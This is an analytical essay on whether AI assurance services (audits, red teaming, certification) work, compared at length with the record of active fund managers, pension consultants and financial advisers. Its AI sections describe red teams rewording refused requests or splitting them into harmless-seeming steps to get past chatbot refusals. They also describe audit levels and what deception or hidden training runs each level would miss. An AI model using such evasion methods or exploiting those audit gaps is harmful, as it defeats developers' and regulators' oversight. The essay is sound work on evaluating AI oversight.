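# Why ineffective safety practices might persist in an AI assurance industry

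## What AI assurance services claim to do

AI assurance means checking an AI system or its developer and reporting to others how far they can trust it. Developers pay outside firms and non-profit groups to audit their safety practices, attack their models to find weaknesses, and certify their products. Demand is growing. Six American technology companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Few of these services come with evidence that they reduce harm. Auditors, red teams and certifiers could prosper without such evidence if their customers mainly want something else, such as a signature that satisfies an insurer, or if they cannot tell good checking from bad.

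### The services

People in the field do not yet share a vocabulary. Many writers use "audit" to mean assurance as a whole, which hides some useful distinctions. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who perform AI assurance, write standards for it or train its staff. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance exists to validate claims about an AI system's performance and risk, but disagreed about how to put the necessary skills into practice and who should vouch for the people doing the work.

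An *audit*, in the narrower sense, is a systematic check of claims or practices against evidence and a stated standard. For example, an auditor might check a developer's records to see whether staff tested every model before release, as the developer promised. *Red teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. A red team may reword a request that a chatbot has refused, or break it into steps that each seem harmless.

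*Certification* is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, an AI agent that interviews the firm's own staff by voice to record their expertise. The certificate is based on more than 900 technical tests and on AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that it is "evidence of rigor" but gives no immunity from risk. This modest claim is probably accurate. The number of tests measures effort, but readers cannot infer from it how many faults the tests missed.

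An *assurer* is any person or firm that sells or performs this work. A *relying party* is someone who acts on the assurer's report but did not commission it, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Suppose a developer about to release a chatbot hires a small red team for three weeks to learn whether the chatbot would help a novice break into computer networks. The team finds a dozen phrasings that get past the chatbot's refusals. The developer blocks them, and the team writes a letter stating that it found no remaining sign that the chatbot gives attackers serious help. The team could be making any of three different claims with that letter.

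One claim is that the team finds faults. The dozen phrasings prove that it finds some, but nobody knows what share of the total they represent. A planted-fault test would measure that share. Someone builds weaknesses into a chatbot without telling the team where they are, then counts how many the team finds and how many false alarms it raises. The developer's own staff should get the same three weeks with the same chatbot, because an outside team adds little if it finds only what insiders would have found.

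The harmful content a red team finds also has to make a difference to what people can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team exercises stop once harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely compare that content with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. If the twelve answers only repeat a public manual, blocking them may not protect anyone.

AI assurance services also claim that being checked changes what a developer does. This could be true even if the red team finds very little, because a developer who expects an inspection may fix problems beforehand. It could also be false if the developer ignores an excellent team's report. To establish the claim, researchers would compare developers who undergo checks with similar developers who do not, counting safeguard failures or harm after release rather than fixes, which only show activity.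 Ideally, a lottery would decide who gets checked, because careful developers are more likely to volunteer and a simple comparison would credit the red team with safety that was already there.

The remaining claim is that an assurer's report lets outsiders tell safer systems from less safe ones. One could test this by recording assurers' verdicts in advance, following the systems through comparable use, and checking whether those with better verdicts cause fewer serious incidents. The verdicts have to differ, because a customer can't use them to choose among chatbots that all receive clean reports.

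Changing developers' conduct can make it harder to sort their systems. Assurers commonly let a developer fix problems before the report comes out. A red team that gets every fault fixed this way has done its job as well as it can, and its letters will all look alike. The letters could then distinguish tested chatbots from untested ones, but only if they also reveal whether the developer ignored the advice.

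Assurers have explained how their work is meant to help. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, Apollo Research, which itself tests models, says it expects tests of a model's behaviour to reveal risks directly, let safety researchers learn from repeated attempts where they might otherwise get only one, and give governments evidence to act on. Researchers can use an account like this to decide what to measure, but they still have to measure whether the tests have these effects.

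### Why "not demonstrated" is different from "does not work"

*Demonstrated efficacy* is evidence that using a practice is better than going without it at finding real faults, reducing harm or sorting safer systems from less safe ones. If nobody has run such a comparison on the red team in the example, its efficacy is undemonstrated. The team may have closed off the one phrasing that a real attacker would have used, or it may have spent three weeks on faults that the developer's engineers would have caught in an afternoon. The paperwork would show the same twelve phrasings, twelve repairs and clean letter in both cases.

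Calling the service ineffective would also require evidence. A planted-fault test in which the team did no better than untrained staff would count, if it used enough faults of the right kind. A comparison of ten chatbots over six months, with no serious incident at any of them, would be weak evidence either way, because the harms in question may be too rare to show up. The team's own letter has the same limitation. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result can be strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare catastrophic ones.

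*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence of usability or effectiveness. That figure describes what the tools' makers and users had shown, so it is not a failure rate. The paper offers initial evidence for its own assurance framework from pilots on two real systems and interviews with experts. It counts a framework as effective if it can diagnose problems, suggest suitable solutions and improve the practices around a system. These criteria are a reasonable start, but a framework could meet them without anyone learning whether users came to less harm.

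Some data needed for stronger tests do not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses of AI. It also reports that no standardised external audits check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the published policies that set out when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection.

### Who commissions, pays for and relies on the work

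The developer usually starts the process by picking the assurer, negotiating a confidential contract and deciding how much the assurer may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most of the organisations that assess AI. When the developer chooses and pays the assurer, the arrangement is called an *auditee-pays model*, and it creates conflicts of interest familiar from financial auditing. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. The specialist workforce across the public and private sectors was probably only a few hundred people at the start of 2026.

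The term "third-party" can make assurance services look more independent than they are. Groves and colleagues reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and call a hired outsider "second-party". By that definition, much of what the industry sells as third-party assurance is second-party, though they concede that the distinction is less clear in practice.

Relying parties have mostly had no part in these arrangements. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, observes that consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what developers say about their own tests. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who founded the institute, AVERI, told Kahn that demand for audits might come from large companies that buy AI models, insurers that cover them, investors and regulators. AVERI promotes auditing but does not sell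 it. Its donors include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which writes standards that auditors would check against. According to the Journal of Accountancy, that company is also piloting an assurance certification with the American accountants' professional body, with a full launch planned for early 2027.

Even a relying party who receives a report may misread it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broad endorsement. In the running example, a hospital might take the letter about network attacks as a sign that the chatbot gives safe medical advice. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from strict entry requirements, but the point about scope does not depend on that interest.

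### What assurers could see and do at the start of 2026

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Most assurers had *black-box access*, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers, much as a customer can. They rarely saw its training data, its internal workings or even basic documents about how the developer had built it. They seldom got access more than a few weeks before launch. Some providers updated a model during an evaluation, or substituted a weaker one without notice when their servers were overloaded.

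The rigour of AI assurance work was limited. Tests rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Red-team results depended heavily on the skill of the team. Assessors disagreed about what counts as a dangerous capability, and many never stated what result would make a model fail the assessment. Testing also could not rule out that a model was capable of worse behaviour than the assessors had found.

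Public reporting was limited. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks, might mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. Assurance work focused on models, mainly on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. There was no known outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Assurers' independence was limited because participation was voluntary and an assurer who embarrassed a developer could lose access to its next model.

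Several of the authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Where they had no published source, they relied on their own experience. Insiders are likely to know about broken interfaces and three-day deadlines. But when they complain about access and budgets, they are also asking for more of both, so their description of working conditions is more credible than the inference that better conditions would make AI safer.

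### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how much to rely on an auditor's report. At the lower levels, the auditor trusts much of what the developer says, while at the highest level the auditor tries to rule out deliberate deception.

| Level | Typical engagement | What the authors expect it to detect | What they expect it to miss | Rough cost |
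|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the workings of key systems, internal records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable test results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
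| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

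The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The three-week red team would sit at about AAL-1. It could miss faults or commit an *abstraction error*, the paper's term for a correct finding about one part that misleads people about the whole. For example, the team might be right about the chatbot it tested while the developer runs a riskier version internally or relaxes a filter the week after the letter goes out. Deeper and longer access should reduce such errors, but the levels describe what an auditor examines, and the detection columns list informed expectations. No one has yet shown by experiment how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than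 an AAL-1 audit of the same company.

### Why good auditing might improve safety

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes a case for auditing that touches all three claims. It argues that outsiders bring expertise a developer may lack and have no launch date to meet. The best direct evidence concerns finding faults. Government testers in Britain and the United States identified safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This shows that outside testing can lead to repairs, but it doesn't show what the testers missed or whether the developers would have found the same problems alone.

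Audits could improve developers' conduct, according to the paper, because developers who know that a review is coming will invest earlier in safeguards. Auditors who work with several companies can also carry good methods from one to another. The paper also argues that audits could help distinguish careful developers from careless ones, who can currently make the same safety claims at lower cost. Credible audits would let customers and insurers reward developers who are actually careful.

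These predictions are plausible, but their support comes largely from other industries, whose record is mixed. Brundage and colleagues cite independent product testing as a success. They also discuss Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, and concede that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Among other remedies, they propose research on auditors themselves, for example on whether two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose arbitrary judgements, but not blind spots that the auditors share. Finding those would require testing auditors on known faults.

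Fund management shows that a service can survive poor results when its buyers struggle to judge it, even with the evidence available. Active funds pick investments to try to beat the market, while index funds hold the market at low cost, so researchers can compare the two to measure what an active manager adds. For decades, most active managers did not add enough to justify their fees, yet the industry kept its clients.

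## The performance record of active fund managers

Mutual funds publish their returns, so anyone can check whether a fund beat the market last year. Returns alone do not measure skill, because a manager can raise them by taking more risk. For example, a fund that borrows to buy extra shares will beat a rising market. Cochrane and Moskowitz point out in *Luck versus Skill* that investors could borrow and buy an index fund themselves, without paying anyone to pick stocks.

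*Alpha* is the return a fund earns beyond that of a passive portfolio with comparable risks. Suppose Treasury bills pay 3%, the market returns 8%, and a fund's value moves 1.2 times as much as the market. An investor could match that risk by borrowing at 3% to hold $1.20 of an index fund for every dollar of savings, which would return 3 + 1.2 × (8 − 3) = 9%. If the fund returned 8.6%, it beat the market but had an alpha of −0.4%.

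Michael Jensen introduced this measure in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945–1964* (1968). Across 115 American funds, he found an average alpha of about −1.1% a year after expenses and about −0.4% before expenses. Later researchers refined the passive portfolio to also match a fund's mix of small and large companies, its mix of cheap and expensive shares, and sometimes its exposure to shares that have recently risen. An investor can follow any of these patterns mechanically, so a manager gets credit only for the return they don't explain.

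### Sharpe's arithmetic

William Sharpe argued in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that active investors as a group must do worse than index investors after costs, however talented they are. Suppose the market returns 8%. Index investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, so they earn 8% before costs. Active investors together hold the rest of the market in the same proportions, so they also average 8% before costs. If index investors pay 0.05% a year in costs and active investors pay 0.80%, index investors keep 7.95% and active investors average 7.20%.

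Some active investors can still beat the market, but their gains over it come from other active investors. If the market returns 8% and half of the actively invested money earns 10% before costs, the other half must earn 6%. After costs of 0.8 percentage points, the two halves earn 9.2% and 5.2%.

The argument applies to the average dollar invested, not the average fund. Suppose one fund with $9 billion beats the market by 0.1 percentage points, gaining $9 million relative to the market, while nine funds with $100 million each trail it by one percentage point, losing a total of $9 million relative to the market. Nine of the ten funds have lagged the market before fees, but the average dollar has matched it. Headlines about the share of funds that fail to beat an index can therefore sound worse than the average client's experience.

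Sharpe's conclusion also covers all active investors, including hedge funds and people who trade from home, so mutual funds could in principle do well at the expense of the others. And index funds do not hold the market perfectly, because they have to trade when a company issues shares or joins an index, and active traders can profit from that. We therefore need data to find out how professional fund managers have performed.

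### Luck and skill among American funds

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied active US share funds from January 1984 to September 2006. Fund companies often start small funds privately and open only the successful ones to the public, which biases the early records upward. To reduce this bias, Fama and French included a fund only after it had reached $5 million in assets, which left 3,156 funds.

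Pooled and weighted by assets, the funds had an alpha before expenses of between −0.18% and 0.13% a year, depending on the benchmark, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. After expenses, it was between −0.81% and −1.13%. The market's movements accounted for 99% of the variation in the pool's returns, so clients had collectively paid active fees for something very close to an index fund.

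Even if the average is near zero, some managers could be good, with their gains offset by the losses of bad ones. But among thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by chance. Fama and French therefore needed to know how good the best records would look if funds differed only in luck.

They estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns, which set true alpha to zero but kept the monthly variation. They then built an artificial history by drawing 273 months at random from the period's 273, with repeats allowed. They used the same months for every fund, so funds that tended to rise and fall together still did. They re-estimated every fund's alpha from this history, and repeated the drawing and estimation 10,000 times.

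They compared funds by t-statistic, which is alpha divided by its standard error, because a fund with a short or erratic record can easily show a large alpha by chance. The table gives t-statistics for the simulated and real funds, measured against a benchmark that accounts for the market, company size and how cheap the shares are.

| Rank among funds | Simulated, true alpha of zero | Real funds after expenses | Real funds before expenses |
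|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 98th percentile | 2.13 | 2.17 | 2.72 |

Fama and French compared real funds with simulated funds whose true alpha was zero after expenses, meaning that their managers earned just enough extra return to cover what clients paid. At nearly every rank, the real funds did worse. Real funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmark by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, which most clients would take as proof of talent. In about 90% of the simulations, however, the simulated funds at that rank did better. Only the top 2% or so of real funds kept up with the simulated ones, and they too fell behind once Fama and French adjusted for the funds' exposure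 to stocks that had recently done well or badly.

Active managers' results look better before expenses. The best funds did better than would be expected from luck alone, and the worst did worse, so some managers have skill and others make choices that reliably lose money. Fama and French estimate that true alpha before expenses follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. This implies that about one-sixth of funds have a true alpha above 1.25%, and only about 2.4% have one above 2.5%. High alphas were rarer among funds with more than $250 million. These figures slightly understate stock-picking ability, because Fama and French could not add back trading costs, which funds do not report.

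### Why one record proves little

Suppose a manager has a true alpha of 1.25% a year, enough to rank in the top sixth on Fama and French's estimate, and luck moves the fund's return about 5 percentage points above or below its benchmark in a typical year. Luck averages out slowly because its effect on the average return shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, as Cochrane explains in notes on the paper.

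After T years, the standard error of the manager's alpha is 5/√T, so the expected t-statistic is 1.25 × √T / 5. Researchers commonly want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they rule out luck, which takes (2 × 5 / 1.25)² = 64 years.

After ten years, the manager's expected t-statistic is about 0.8. It reaches 2, the level needed to pass the test, after 64 years, and even then the manager has only about an even chance of passing, because luck could push the result to either side of 2. If the manager charges 1% a year, clients are left with an alpha of 0.25%, which takes 1,600 years to detect. Out of 3,000 managers with no skill, roughly 70 would pass the test by luck.

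Fama and French could estimate the spread of skill because they had data on thousands of funds. The standard error of a single fund's alpha averaged 3.4% a year, almost three times the spread they were trying to measure, so clients can learn almost nothing about the skill of the manager they hired. A developer choosing a red team has even less evidence, because there are no monthly returns to study and years may pass between the incidents that would expose a bad choice.

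### The S&P scorecards

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, has compared active funds with its indices since 2002. It earns licence fees from index funds, so it gains when investors move from active managers to index funds. Its main US scorecard draws on the University of Chicago database that Fama and French used. There is little reason to doubt the returns, but the choice of benchmark and the way of counting deserve more scrutiny.

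*SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of funds that invest in large US companies lagged the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. In 2025, the fourth-worst year in 25, 79% lagged. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) notes that the majority of large-cap funds beat the index in only three of those 25 years.

Results for other kinds of fund vary more from period to period. In 2025 only 41% of small-cap funds lagged their index, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026), but 69% did in the first half of 2026. The change probably reflects the performance of larger companies rather than a sudden loss of skill among managers. Large companies beat small ones in 2025 and then fell behind, which first helped and then hurt small-cap funds that owned some bigger companies, relative to their index. Active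 managers also have good periods, and only 38% of emerging-market funds lagged in the first half of 2026.

The proportion of funds that lag the index mostly rises over longer periods. Edwards reports in *SPIVA By the Numbers* that 67% of large-cap funds lagged over the three years to the end of 2025 and 89% over five. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95.0% of all US share funds lagged the broader S&P Composite 1500 over 20 years.

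The 95% figure counts every fund that closed as an underperformer, so it should not be read as the share of managers who chose bad investments. S&P starts with every fund on sale at the beginning of a period and, as Edwards explains, counts how many survived and beat the benchmark. Only 47.3% of funds lasted the full 20 years, so more than half would have failed this test whatever they had earned. The rule makes sense for someone choosing a fund in 2005, who could not have known which ones would close. Poor performers also close more often.

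Swedroe puts active funds' shortfall at 2.59% a year when every fund counts equally and 1.47% when funds are weighted by assets. Larger funds did better, so the average client lost less than the average fund did.

Morningstar, a fund-research company, compares active funds with real passive funds rather than with an index, which nobody can invest in for free. In its *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026), 21% of active funds survived and beat their passive counterparts over the ten years to 2025. Large-cap growth funds, which buy big companies with fast-rising profits, did especially badly. Fewer than 1% of those that existed two decades ago have outperformed since, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*.

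S&P also adds fees back to see whether they explain the results. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty report in *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* that 86% of large-cap mutual funds lagged the S&P 500 after fees over the ten years to 2025, and 78% lagged before fees. They conclude that fees alone cannot explain most of the underperformance in shares.

This result can be consistent with Fama and French's finding of a pooled alpha near zero before expenses, because the two calculations measure different things. S&P counts each fund equally, while Fama and French weighted funds by assets. S&P also adjusts for the kinds of shares a fund holds only by assigning it a benchmark. In that decade, the S&P 500 returned 14.8% a year and S&P's index of mid-sized companies returned 10.7%. A large-cap fund with a tenth of its money in mid-sized companies would have trailed the S&P 500 by about 0.4 percentage points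 a year, even if it had chosen average companies of each size.

#### Do winners keep winning?

If skill drives returns, good funds should tend to stay good. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, found that 29% of large-cap funds in the top quarter for 2023 stayed there in both of the next two years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. But *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, by Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski, had found no large-cap fund that stayed in the top quarter throughout the three years to 2024, which weakens the evidence for skill.

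Of the large-cap funds in the bottom quarter for performance from 2020 to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the following three years. Only 6% of the funds that had been in the top quarter stayed there. Changing market fashions are a more likely explanation for this reversal than changes in managers' skill, because funds that own the same type of share rise together when it is in favour and fall together when it is not.

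Ganti and colleagues found that none of the 164 large-cap funds in the top quarter for 2021 stayed there every year through 2025, but chance alone would leave less than one such fund on average. Their result for the top half is a little more useful, with 4.5% of large-cap funds staying there throughout, against 6.25% expected by chance. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that success tends to come from luck.

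The data alone cannot support that conclusion. The 4.5% represents 15 funds, not far below the 21 or so expected by chance. Among all US share funds the figure was 7.9%, slightly better than chance. The test is also likely to miss real skill. The manager in the 64-year example has about a 60% chance of finishing in the top half in any one year, so the chance of doing it four years running is only about 13%. Fama and French similarly complain that persistence tests sort funds on short records that are mostly noise.

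### Evidence that some managers have skill

Fama and French's pessimistic view of the top funds depends partly on their simulation method. Kosowski and colleagues (2006) had used a similar method and concluded that a substantial share of funds beat the market after costs. To find out why the results differed, Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated funds, knowing in advance which ones were the winners.

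Kosowski's method too often found winners when there were none. It simulated each fund separately and so ignored the tendency of funds to do well or badly together. Fama and French's method had the opposite fault and missed real winners.

The problem came from funds with short histories. Fama and French included funds with as few as eight months of returns, and their simulations drew months from the whole period, including months when a young fund did not exist. In one of Harvey and Liu's examples, a fund with 23 months of real returns had between 11 and about 42 in the simulations. Very short records produce extreme t-statistics by chance, and the longer records do not offset them. The simulations of pure luck therefore produced too many funds that looked skilled, which made it harder to identify the funds that really were.

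Harvey and Liu propose two corrections: dropping funds with short histories, for example under 60 months, or discarding implausible t-statistics from the simulations. With either correction, the evidence that some funds outperform falls between the findings of the two earlier studies. But dropping short-lived funds introduces survivorship bias, because funds that last five years tend to be better ones. Fama and French had already attributed some of Kosowski's more favorable results to a 60-month rule.

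Harvey and Liu give good reason to think that Fama and French undercounted the managers whose returns more than covered their costs. Their criticism does not affect the finding that the average dollar in active funds lost about as much as clients paid in expenses, because that finding did not rely on simulation.

*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2015) makes the more basic objection that alpha is the wrong measure of skill because it ignores the size of the fund. A manager who beats the benchmark by 5% on $10 million takes $500,000 a year from the market, while one who beats it by 0.5% on $10 billion takes $50 million. The manager with the lower alpha has done far more valuable work, and probably harder work, because large trades move prices against the trader.

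They therefore multiplied each fund's alpha before fees by its assets, measuring alpha against index funds that investors could actually have bought. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between managers lasted up to ten years. Better managers ran larger funds and earned more in fees. The typical fund still lost value on this measure, but managers who added value managed most of the money.

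This result is closer to Fama and French's than it first appears. The average fund in their sample had $648 million in assets, and $3.2 million is about 0.5% of that. Their estimates of pooled alpha before expenses were lower, but within two standard errors of 0.5%. The comparison is rough because the samples and periods are not the same. Still, the studies differ more in how they define skill than in the returns they report.

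If a manager adds $3.2 million and charges $3.2 million in fees, clients gain nothing over an index fund. Berk and Green's theory, in which clients add money to good funds until the advantage is gone, predicts this outcome. Fama and French found that clients did worse than this, with an alpha after fees clearly below zero.

Large institutions may have done better than ordinary savers. *Asset Managers* (Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse, 2021) covers $18 trillion that pension funds and other institutions had placed with professional managers. Between 2000 and 2012, these accounts beat their benchmarks by 0.86% a year before fees and 0.42% after fees. Clients who could bargain over fees therefore kept about half of the gain, which is the best evidence here of a service worth its price.

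The gain came mainly from holding more of the kinds of shares and bonds that did well, rather than from picking individual winners. Institutions could not easily have bought the same mix more cheaply at the time, though low-cost exchange-traded funds have since made that easier. More recent figures are less encouraging. Ganti and colleagues found that 87% of institutional large-cap accounts lagged the S&P 500 after fees in the ten years to 2025, and 82% lagged it before fees, even though managers report these returns voluntarily.

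### Skill before fees and value after them

People who say that most fund managers lack skill may mean that, before fees, most managers' investments do no better than a comparable passive portfolio. The evidence for this is weak. If true alpha is centred on zero, as Fama and French estimate, about half of managers have at least a little skill. Berk and van Binsbergen think the managers who handle most of the money have considerable skill.

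People may also mean that clients gain nothing from active management after fees. The evidence for this is strong for American share funds sold to the public. Fama and French estimate that a fund charging 1.25% a year needs a manager from the top sixth just to break even, and clients cannot reliably tell who those managers are.

Over the ten years to 2025, only 19% of the mutual funds that buy medium-term, high-quality bonds lagged their index before fees, but 56% did after fees. Some may have beaten the index by holding riskier bonds than it contains, and S&P's before-fee figures cover fewer funds than its after-fee figures. Even so, fees turned a good record into a poor one. Similarly, a red team could find real faults and still be poor value if it charges far more than the developer would have spent having its own staff find nearly as many.

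After fees, clients of active managers earned about 1% a year less than they would have in an index fund, yet most of them stayed for decades. If fees had only equalled the gains from the managers' skill, clients would have matched the index fund and had little reason to leave.

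## Why investors kept hiring active managers, and what moved money to index funds

Private savers may keep a poor fund because they never check its record. Pension funds have less excuse, since they employ staff to choose managers and often pay consultants to advise them. Several studies show what influenced the choices of pension funds and household financial advisers, and what returns those choices earned.

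### How pension funds chose their managers

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, examined decisions made between 1994 and 2003 by 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations that run pension funds, endowments and similar pools of money. These sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but that margin mostly disappeared after the hiring. Steve LeCompte, an investment writer who summarised an early draft, reports that managers of domestic shares had beaten the market by 12.0% before they were hired and beat it by 0.7% afterwards.

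Firing managers did not help either. Sponsors fired them for several reasons, including poor returns, but the fired managers typically went on to match their benchmarks and sometimes beat them. Goyal and Wahal also found that sponsors that replaced one manager with another would have earned about as much by keeping the old one.

Investors had some reason to hire recent winners, because a good record is some evidence of skill, but three years is too short to be strong evidence. In the earlier example, the spread was 1.25 percentage points for skill and 5 for a year's luck. Averaging over three years only reduces the spread from luck to 5/√3, or 2.9 points. A manager who has beaten the benchmark by 4 points a year for three years then has an expected true alpha of 4 × 1.25² / (1.25² + 2.9²), or about 0.6 points, and an ordinary fee could use up all of that.

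Sponsors also favored managers they knew. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) examined 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017. A typical candidate, meaning a manager who offered the type of investment the sponsor was hiring for that year, had about a 1% chance of being hired. A personal connection to the sponsor raised that chance by 18%, and a strong connection raised it by 69%. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised it by 29%.

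Connections might have helped sponsors by revealing things about a manager that a written proposal leaves out. Consistent with this, they mattered most for small managers and first-time hires, about whom sponsors know least. But connected managers did not earn better returns after being hired or charge lower fees. Over the three years after hiring, the chosen managers did 0.93% worse in total than those the sponsors had passed over. Public pension systems accounted for all of this gap. Other sponsors did about as well as if they had picked from the list at random.

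As Goyal and colleagues recount, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny predicted in 1992 that the money management industry was too inefficient to continue in its existing form. Two critics replied that the waste could be a stable cost of doing business. Sponsors were still hiring in much the same way 25 years later, which so far favors the critics' view.

### Consultants who did not publish their own record

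Many sponsors rely on investment consultants, who draw up shortlists of recommended managers. *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) took consultants' recommendations of American share funds from annual surveys between 1999 and 2011 and matched them to the returns of some 1,900 funds. About 29 consultants answered each year, and by 2011 the respondents had about 90% of the worldwide market.

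Past returns had little influence on which funds consultants recommended. Moving a fund from the bottom to the top of the performance ranking gained it about half a recommendation, while the same move for its manager on "soft" qualities, such as clear decision-making and a consistent investment philosophy, gained it about six. Good client service, including useful reports, added just over one. The consultants assigned the soft scores themselves, so the scores may partly reflect a liking they had already formed for other reasons.

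When a third of the consultants began recommending a fund, it grew by around 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. But recommended funds earned 1.00 percentage point a year less than other funds when every fund counted equally. Size seems to explain this shortfall, because consultants favoured large funds, which did worse. Jenkinson and colleagues found no significant difference when they weighted funds by assets. A consultant could reasonably answer that small funds cannot absorb a big pension fund's money, but even after adjusting for size, the study found no sign that the recommendations helped.

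Sponsors may value consultants for reassurance, or to help defend a choice that goes wrong. They may also not know how good the consultants' recommendations are. Consultants expect fund managers to disclose their returns in full but do not publish their own past recommendations, so sponsors cannot check how those recommendations turned out.

Britain's financial regulator could demand the missing records and obtained them from three leading consultants that together had about 60% of the British market. *Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the records with the consultants' marketing. The consultants claimed excess returns of between 1.64% and 2.51% a year for the funds they recommended. Between 2006 and 2015, those funds earned 0.20% a year less than similar funds available to institutions.

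The consultants produced the higher figures without inventing data. They compared their picks with market indices, which institutional funds in general were already beating before fees. If the average fund beats its index by half a percentage point, a consultant who picks at random can truthfully advertise half a point of outperformance. Some consultants counted returns from before a fund joined the database, and managers tend to report those earlier returns when they are good. Some counted only funds that had stayed on the recommended list for a minimum period, which excluded many of the failures. Some left out funds or whole categories without a clear reason.

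One consultant advertised that 88% of its recommended funds beat their benchmarks over five years, and another claimed 76%. Cookson and colleagues found that about 52% of recommended funds beat the median fund of the same type. Ranking the consultants by their claims did not give the same order as ranking them by their results, so even a sceptical sponsor who assumed that they all exaggerated equally could not have relied on the highest claim to find the best consultant.

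The advice was also cheap. Consultants charged a client with around $1 billion about 0.02% a year, or $200,000, for all their advisory services. British law requires pension trustees to take expert advice on investments, which usually means hiring a consultant, so consultants have customers whether or not their recommendations work. A rule requiring AI developers to hire auditors would do the same for auditors.

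### Advisers who followed their own bad advice

Most households that want help with investing go to a financial adviser, who often earns commission on the funds clients buy. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people posing as clients to advisers. Some brought a portfolio with a known fault, such as a heavy holding of one company's shares or a collection of funds that had recently done well, while others brought a sound portfolio of very cheap index funds.

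This was much like a planted-fault test. The researchers decided what each visitor would bring, so they could see how advisers responded to both good and bad portfolios. The advisers often failed to correct the faults, and they encouraged clients to chase recent returns. They also recommended expensive active funds to clients who already had diversified, low-cost portfolios. The advice tended to favour whatever paid the adviser, which suggests a conflict of interest, but an adviser who sincerely believed in active management would have recommended the same funds.

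One way to separate these explanations is to look at what advisers buy for themselves. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) did this with records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. If commissions were the only explanation, advisers should have sold expensive funds to clients and bought cheaper ones for themselves.

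| | Clients | Advisers' own portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in index and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average annual fund fee | 2.36% | 2.43% |
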